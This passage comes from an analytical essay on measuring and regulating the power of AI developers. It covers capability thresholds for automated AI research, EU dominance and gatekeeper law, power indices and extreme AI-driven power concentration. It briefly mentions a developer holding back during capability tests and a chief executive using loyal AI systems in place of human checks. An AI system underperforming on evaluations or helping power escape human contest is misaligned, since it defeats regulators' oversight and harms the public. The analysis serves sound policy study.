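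The threshold is set on an ability, so it is closer to what people fear than a revenue threshold is. It also captures an acceleration that a training compute threshold would miss. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration.

But the ability belongs to an organisation. A hospital that bought the same model would not start producing better models, because it lacks Anthropic's researchers, chips, data and unpublished methods. As with Ana and her assistant at the archive, the holder is the company and its models together. California's latest recommendations, by contrast, describe recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input, and would give the state power to limit it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is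 getting even stronger*, 2026). A company in which people and models work together could greatly speed up its AI development without meeting that definition.

Comparing a company with its own past can also treat companies unequally. Suppose one developer's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, while a second developer's has always risen by 30. Only the first has doubled its pace, although the second is improving faster. A company could also make a future doubling less likely to show up by reporting a higher starting rate.

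Relying on forecasts lets a company act before it has a capability, as a preventive rule requires, but such forecasts are very hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. Under ARI's proposal, developers would send the government confidential quarterly figures on how far they had automated their research, which would help with secrecy but wouldn't remove the uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence.

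Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that legal duties based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold before observing the full effect, which is mildly reassuring. But Anthropic wrote that threshold and can revise it. A company that faced a shutdown order for crossing a threshold in state law might be less willing to investigate.

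### Two developers with the same compute

Imagine two developers, Alder and Birch, whose models took the same amount of compute to train and score equally well on every test.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Annual revenue | $600 million | $600 million |
| Users | 400 million people, through a phone maker | 30,000 researchers in 300 laboratories |
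| Cloud suppliers | Three | One, which can leave at a month's notice |
| State backing | The defence ministry relies on its systems | None |

SB 53 treats them identically, and so would a test based only on the models' capabilities. Both are also far above the EU's compute threshold, so the Commission could apply the extra duties without considering Alder's enormous number of users.

If Alder and Birch could each make their users 1 percentage point more likely to believe some false claim, Dahl's *M* would be the same for both companies, but about 4 million more people would believe the claim because of Alder and about 300 more because of Birch.

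Alder's power is also more secure. If each cloud supplier has a 10% chance of cutting off its customer this year, Birch has a 90% chance of keeping its service. If Alder could run everything on any one of its three suppliers, and their decisions were independent, its chance would be 99.9%. That figure is too high if all three buy chips from the same company or would obey the same government order, but Alder would still be safer than Birch.

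The defence ministry's support is harder to assess. Officials might hesitate to order Alder to withdraw a model that the ministry needs. But Alder may come to depend on the contract, which would give the ministry power over Alder. A regulator would have to ask how easily Alder and the ministry could replace each other to find out which effect is larger.

This does not make Alder more powerful in every respect. Alder is a concern for mass manipulation, but Birch might be more worrying for new pathogens because its customers have laboratories. Adding the number of users would improve a threshold for manipulation but would be of little use in one for biological weapons. Rules on market dominance already try to measure positions like Alder's, though for different purposes.

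### Could anyone calculate a developer's POWER?

It would be hard to combine all these facts using the reinforcement-learning measures. To calculate Alder's POWER, we would have to list every situation it might face, and describing the world with only 40 yes-or-no facts would give 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, situations. Faster computers might help with that, but we still wouldn't know how the phone maker, the ministry and Alder's rivals would respond to actions that nobody has tried.

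The result would also be easy to manipulate. Alder could hold back during any test of its skill, and Birch might move ahead if we split "has a new drug" into ten facts about ten diseases.

A company can at least measure a small part of its empowerment by experiment. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, can each recommend one of eight products to all their users, and the sales figures always reveal which product each company chose. Each has log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits of empowerment over sales, although Alder affects the purchases of 400 million people and Birch those of 30,000. The measure depends on the number of distinguishable results, not on how many people they affect or how badly.

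A regulator could still use Tarsney's simplest comparison, which requires no numbers. If Alder signs up a fourth cloud supplier and gives up nothing in return, its power hasn't fallen and may have grown. The regulator could read the contract to check whether it also bars Alder from using some other supplier. But the comparison shows only the direction of the change, so the regulator can't use it to determine whether Alder was already above the threshold.

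## Market dominance and gatekeeper rules: thresholds on a relation

Alder has 400 million users and Birch has 30,000, but these numbers don't show whether the users could go elsewhere. Competition authorities have investigated that question for decades. Under EU law a company may hold a dominant position but must not abuse it, for example by charging unfair prices or cutting off a customer without good reason. Dominance is a threshold because a refusal to supply that is legal for other companies can be illegal for a dominant one.

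The usual test comes from the Court of Justice's *United Brands v Commission* (1978). A company is dominant if its economic strength allows it to behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. Like Emerson's definition, the test depends on other people's alternatives. An investigator has to find out how rivals and buyers would respond if the company raised its prices, but needn't know whether it plans to raise them.

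### Replacing Chiquita

United Brands sold bananas under the Chiquita brand, and the European Commission had found it dominant in several countries. It had between 40 and 45% of sales there, several times as much as its nearest rival. The Court didn't think this share settled the matter, so it also considered what a new competitor would need: plantations in several places, in case disease or a hurricane destroyed a crop, a way to ship fruit that spoils quickly, and a large advertising budget. A newcomer that failed would lose most of its investment. Existing rivals had tried advertising and lower prices without gaining much ground. The Court gave particular weight to the fact that customers kept buying more from United Brands than from anyone else, even though it charged the most.

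United Brands replied that its banana business had been losing money. The Court said that profits don't measure economic strength, which seems right, since a powerful company can be badly run. The Court also rejected the Commission's finding that the prices were unfair, because the Commission hadn't looked into production costs. But it upheld the finding of dominance, so a company can be over the threshold even if nobody proves that it has overcharged.

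### Bananas or fruit?

A market share depends on what counts as the market. United Brands argued that bananas compete with other fresh fruit. If bananas made up a fifth of all fruit sales, a 45% share of bananas would be only a 9% share of fruit. The Court treated bananas as a separate market, partly because they suit small children, old people and the sick, who can't easily eat most other fruit.

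Economists call this reasoning the toothless fallacy. Shops charge everyone the same price, so if enough people with good teeth would switch to apples if banana prices rose, the seller can't exploit people without teeth either. The objection is convincing for bananas but weaker for an AI company that knows who its customers are and can charge a hospital more than a student.

Competition authorities now often ask whether the only seller of a product could profitably raise its price by 5 or 10%. Suppose the seller sells 100 boxes of bananas at €10 each and each box costs €6 to supply, for a profit of €400. At €10.50, the seller earns €4.50 a box and must sell at least 89 boxes to avoid losing profit. If buyers of 12 or more boxes would switch to apples, the increase would reduce profit, and the market should include apples.

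This test can go wrong when a company has already used its power. If the seller has raised its price as far as customers will bear, another 5% will drive many of them away, and they will seem to have good alternatives. This is the cellophane fallacy, named after a 1956 American case about the chemical company DuPont. The example of Oberman's driver raised the same problem of choosing a baseline. The test also needs adapting for a free AI assistant, since raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero. An authority could instead ask how many users would leave if the answers got worse.

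Market share is easier to measure than any of this, and judges rely on it. In 1991 the Court held that a 50% share is enough to show dominance, except in exceptional circumstances. But someone has to define the market first, and the company will dispute the definition. In United Brands, the judgment came more than two years after the Commission's decision.

### The gatekeeper's numbers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, was meant to be quicker. It applies to *gatekeepers*, companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway, and hold an entrenched and durable position. The law presumes that a company meets all three conditions if it reaches these figures:

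| What the law counts | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Size of the company | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year |
| Reach of the service | Available in at least three EU countries |
| People using the service | 45 million a month in the EU, for three years |
| Businesses using the service | 10,000 a year in the EU, for three years |

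A company has two months to report that it has reached these figures, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but its arguments must clearly call it into question. Apple succeeded for its messaging service iMessage, and Microsoft for its search engine Bing.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, contested its designation as a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). It argued that its high market value came mainly from its business in China, and that TikTok was a challenger whose users also used rival platforms. The EU's General Court rejected its case in July 2024, partly because TikTok had grown so quickly. In an ordinary dominance case, users' habit of keeping several apps would have been important evidence, and the Commission would have had to address it before finding the company dominant. Under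 the DMA, it is mostly up to the company to show that such evidence counts against designation.

A company can also try to stay below the thresholds. Meta took steps to keep businesses from selling on Marketplace, and in 2025 the Commission removed it from the list because its number of business users had fallen below the minimum. This may not be evasion, since a marketplace with few businesses is no longer an important gateway for them.

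The two tests could easily give different results for Alder and Birch. Alder would meet the DMA's end-user threshold if 45 million of its users were in the EU, even if they could all switch to another assistant in a minute. Birch, with 30,000 researchers, would not meet it. But if no other system could do the same work for its 300 laboratories, Birch might well be dominant in a small market.

### Two cloud services below the line

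The DMA covers cloud computing. Yet when the Commission reviewed the law, it had not designated any cloud provider, which disappointed many of the people it consulted, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The user counts suit a marketplace or a social network, but someone who watches a film that a streaming company keeps on Amazon's servers probably isn't counted among Amazon's cloud users.

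The Commission therefore opened an investigation into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure in November 2025, applying the three conditions directly. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) announced in June the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, citing their turnover and investment, their long lead over rivals, and the cost to customers of switching. It also says the companies' AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider.

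ICLE's *Clouded Judgment*, from an American research centre, argues that the Commission is confusing gatekeeping with size. That is fair about turnover and investment, which don't show whether customers could leave, but switching costs do bear on that question. It is harder to show that AWS is a gateway. If an online shop moves from AWS to another provider, its customers may not notice, so AWS looks more like the baker's mill than a gate between the baker and his customers. The Commission's evidence shows more clearly that businesses depend on AWS than that they need it to reach anyone in particular.

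AWS also objected that the EU already regulates cloud services through its Data Act (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). From January 2027, that law bans providers from charging customers to switch. If it works well, customers will become less dependent on their providers and part of the Commission's case will weaken.

The Commission planned to decide in November 2026, though Stan warned that the date could slip. On 30 November, *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen* (Dobler, 2026) still described the new duties as something the Commission wanted to impose. Once the duties were imposed, the companies would have six months to comply. The numerical test, which takes weeks, did not cover the two largest cloud services in the EU, and the test that might cover them had already taken a year.

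The law applies to AI indirectly. Its list of services includes virtual assistants and search engines, which might cover some chatbots, but AI models aren't a separate category. Designating AWS and Azure would put duties on companies that supply AI developers with computing power, but would leave open whether any developer was a gatekeeper.

### An index with no scores yet

Competition law deals with companies in markets. In 2025 Kim and colleagues proposed a broader measure, the AI Power Disparity Index, to track how AI changes the balance of power among universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments.

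They define power over someone by adopting a definition of influence that Dahl wrote with Bruce Stinebrickner. Under this definition, as in Dahl's 1976 revision, A's wants must cause B's behaviour to change in the direction A wants. That direction is hard to identify when A is "the technology sector", because Nvidia would like AI chips to be expensive, while the companies that buy them would like lower prices.

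For each pair of actors, the index would describe six dimensions of A's power over B: the base, means, scope and amount, as Dahl did in 1957, and Harsanyi's two costs. Four groups give 12 relations, because A's power over B is separate from B's power over A, so the index would have 72 entries. Replacing the technology sector with ten separate companies would give 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may not be comparable, which was Dahl's reason for refusing to rank the professor against the New Haven police.

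They recommend choosing the measures by the Delphi method. Experts from all four groups would answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again until their views stopped changing. Anonymity should help someone from a small charity disagree with someone from a large company, but agreement among the experts wouldn't show that the measures were good.

When Kim and colleagues published their proposal, the index had no agreed measures, data, weights or scores. The proposal covers only the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on building indices. They still conclude that the technology sector is gaining the most power, pointing to cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. They may be right, but these are bases of power, which they describe as inert, and cheap hardware and widely available models could help universities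 too.

A finished index wouldn't supply a threshold either. Its designers think governments should have more power than companies to make rules, so they don't aim for equal scores, and someone would still have to decide how large a gap is too large.

### Weber's definition and extreme concentration

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. Dahl's 1957 definition drew on Weber's. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a recent paper by Stead and Hobbs, also draws on it, defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Like Russell's "intended effects", these outcomes could be what the holder wants now or what it might come to want.

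This definition and the one in the index both go back to Weber, but they can give different answers. Suppose a factory owner replaces all the workers with robots. The owner can now get goods made despite a strike, so by Stead and Hobbs's definition the owner has more power. The index would change only if the owner's wants now had more effect on what somebody else did.

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme when it meets three conditions. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This definition is useful for deciding which scenarios to worry about, but it would trigger a legal duty far too late. If a regulator could still enforce the duty, that would be evidence that the third condition hadn't been met.

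Some of the earlier signs are ordinary market shares. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A competition authority could check these figures and ask how easily buyers could do without each company.

### Ministries and boardrooms

The authority could assess less of a government's power. EU competition law applies to anyone who carries on an economic activity, and imposing export controls isn't one. Lutnick could cut off the whole world's access to two models without having any market share. Military power can also be out of proportion to sales. A company might earn very little from targeting software that an army couldn't fight without.

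We also learn little about power inside a company from competition law, because it treats a company and its subsidiaries as one unit. Stead and Hobbs point out that company leaders have had to rely on boards and senior executives, who could remove them or refuse to cooperate. A chief executive with enough loyal AI systems might no longer need most of these people, yet the company's market share could stay the same.

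### Three companies that never speak

Groups of companies are a harder case. The EU's ban on abuse covers "one or more" companies, so several can be collectively dominant if they act alike, even without an agreement. In *Airtours v Commission* (2002), a case about British package holidays, an EU court set three conditions for collective dominance. Each company must be able to see what the others are doing. Each must have a reason to keep acting like the others, such as fear of retaliation. Customers and smaller competitors must be unable to disrupt the shared conduct. The Commission had blocked a merger because it expected the three large companies that remained to act alike, but the court annulled the decision for lack of proof.

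Here is how the first two conditions work together. Suppose three AI companies charge the same high price and each earns €10 million a year. A company that secretly offered discounts would earn €25 million a year until the others noticed, and a price war would then leave each of them with €2 million a year. If each values next year's profit at 80% of this year's, keeping the high price forever is worth

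10/(1 − 0.8) = €50 million

If the other companies would notice a price cut after one year, making one is worth 25 + 2 × 0.8/0.2 = €33 million, so no company does it. If they would take three years to notice, it is worth about €66 million, and the high price collapses. The companies' power over their customers therefore depends on how quickly they can see one another's prices, which an investigator wouldn't learn by studying any one company.

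Identical prices don't prove collective dominance, since companies that buy the same chips and compete hard may charge nearly the same prices. The DMA doesn't test for collective dominance because it assesses each company separately. If three assistants with 40 million EU users each imposed the same terms, none would reach the threshold of 45 million.
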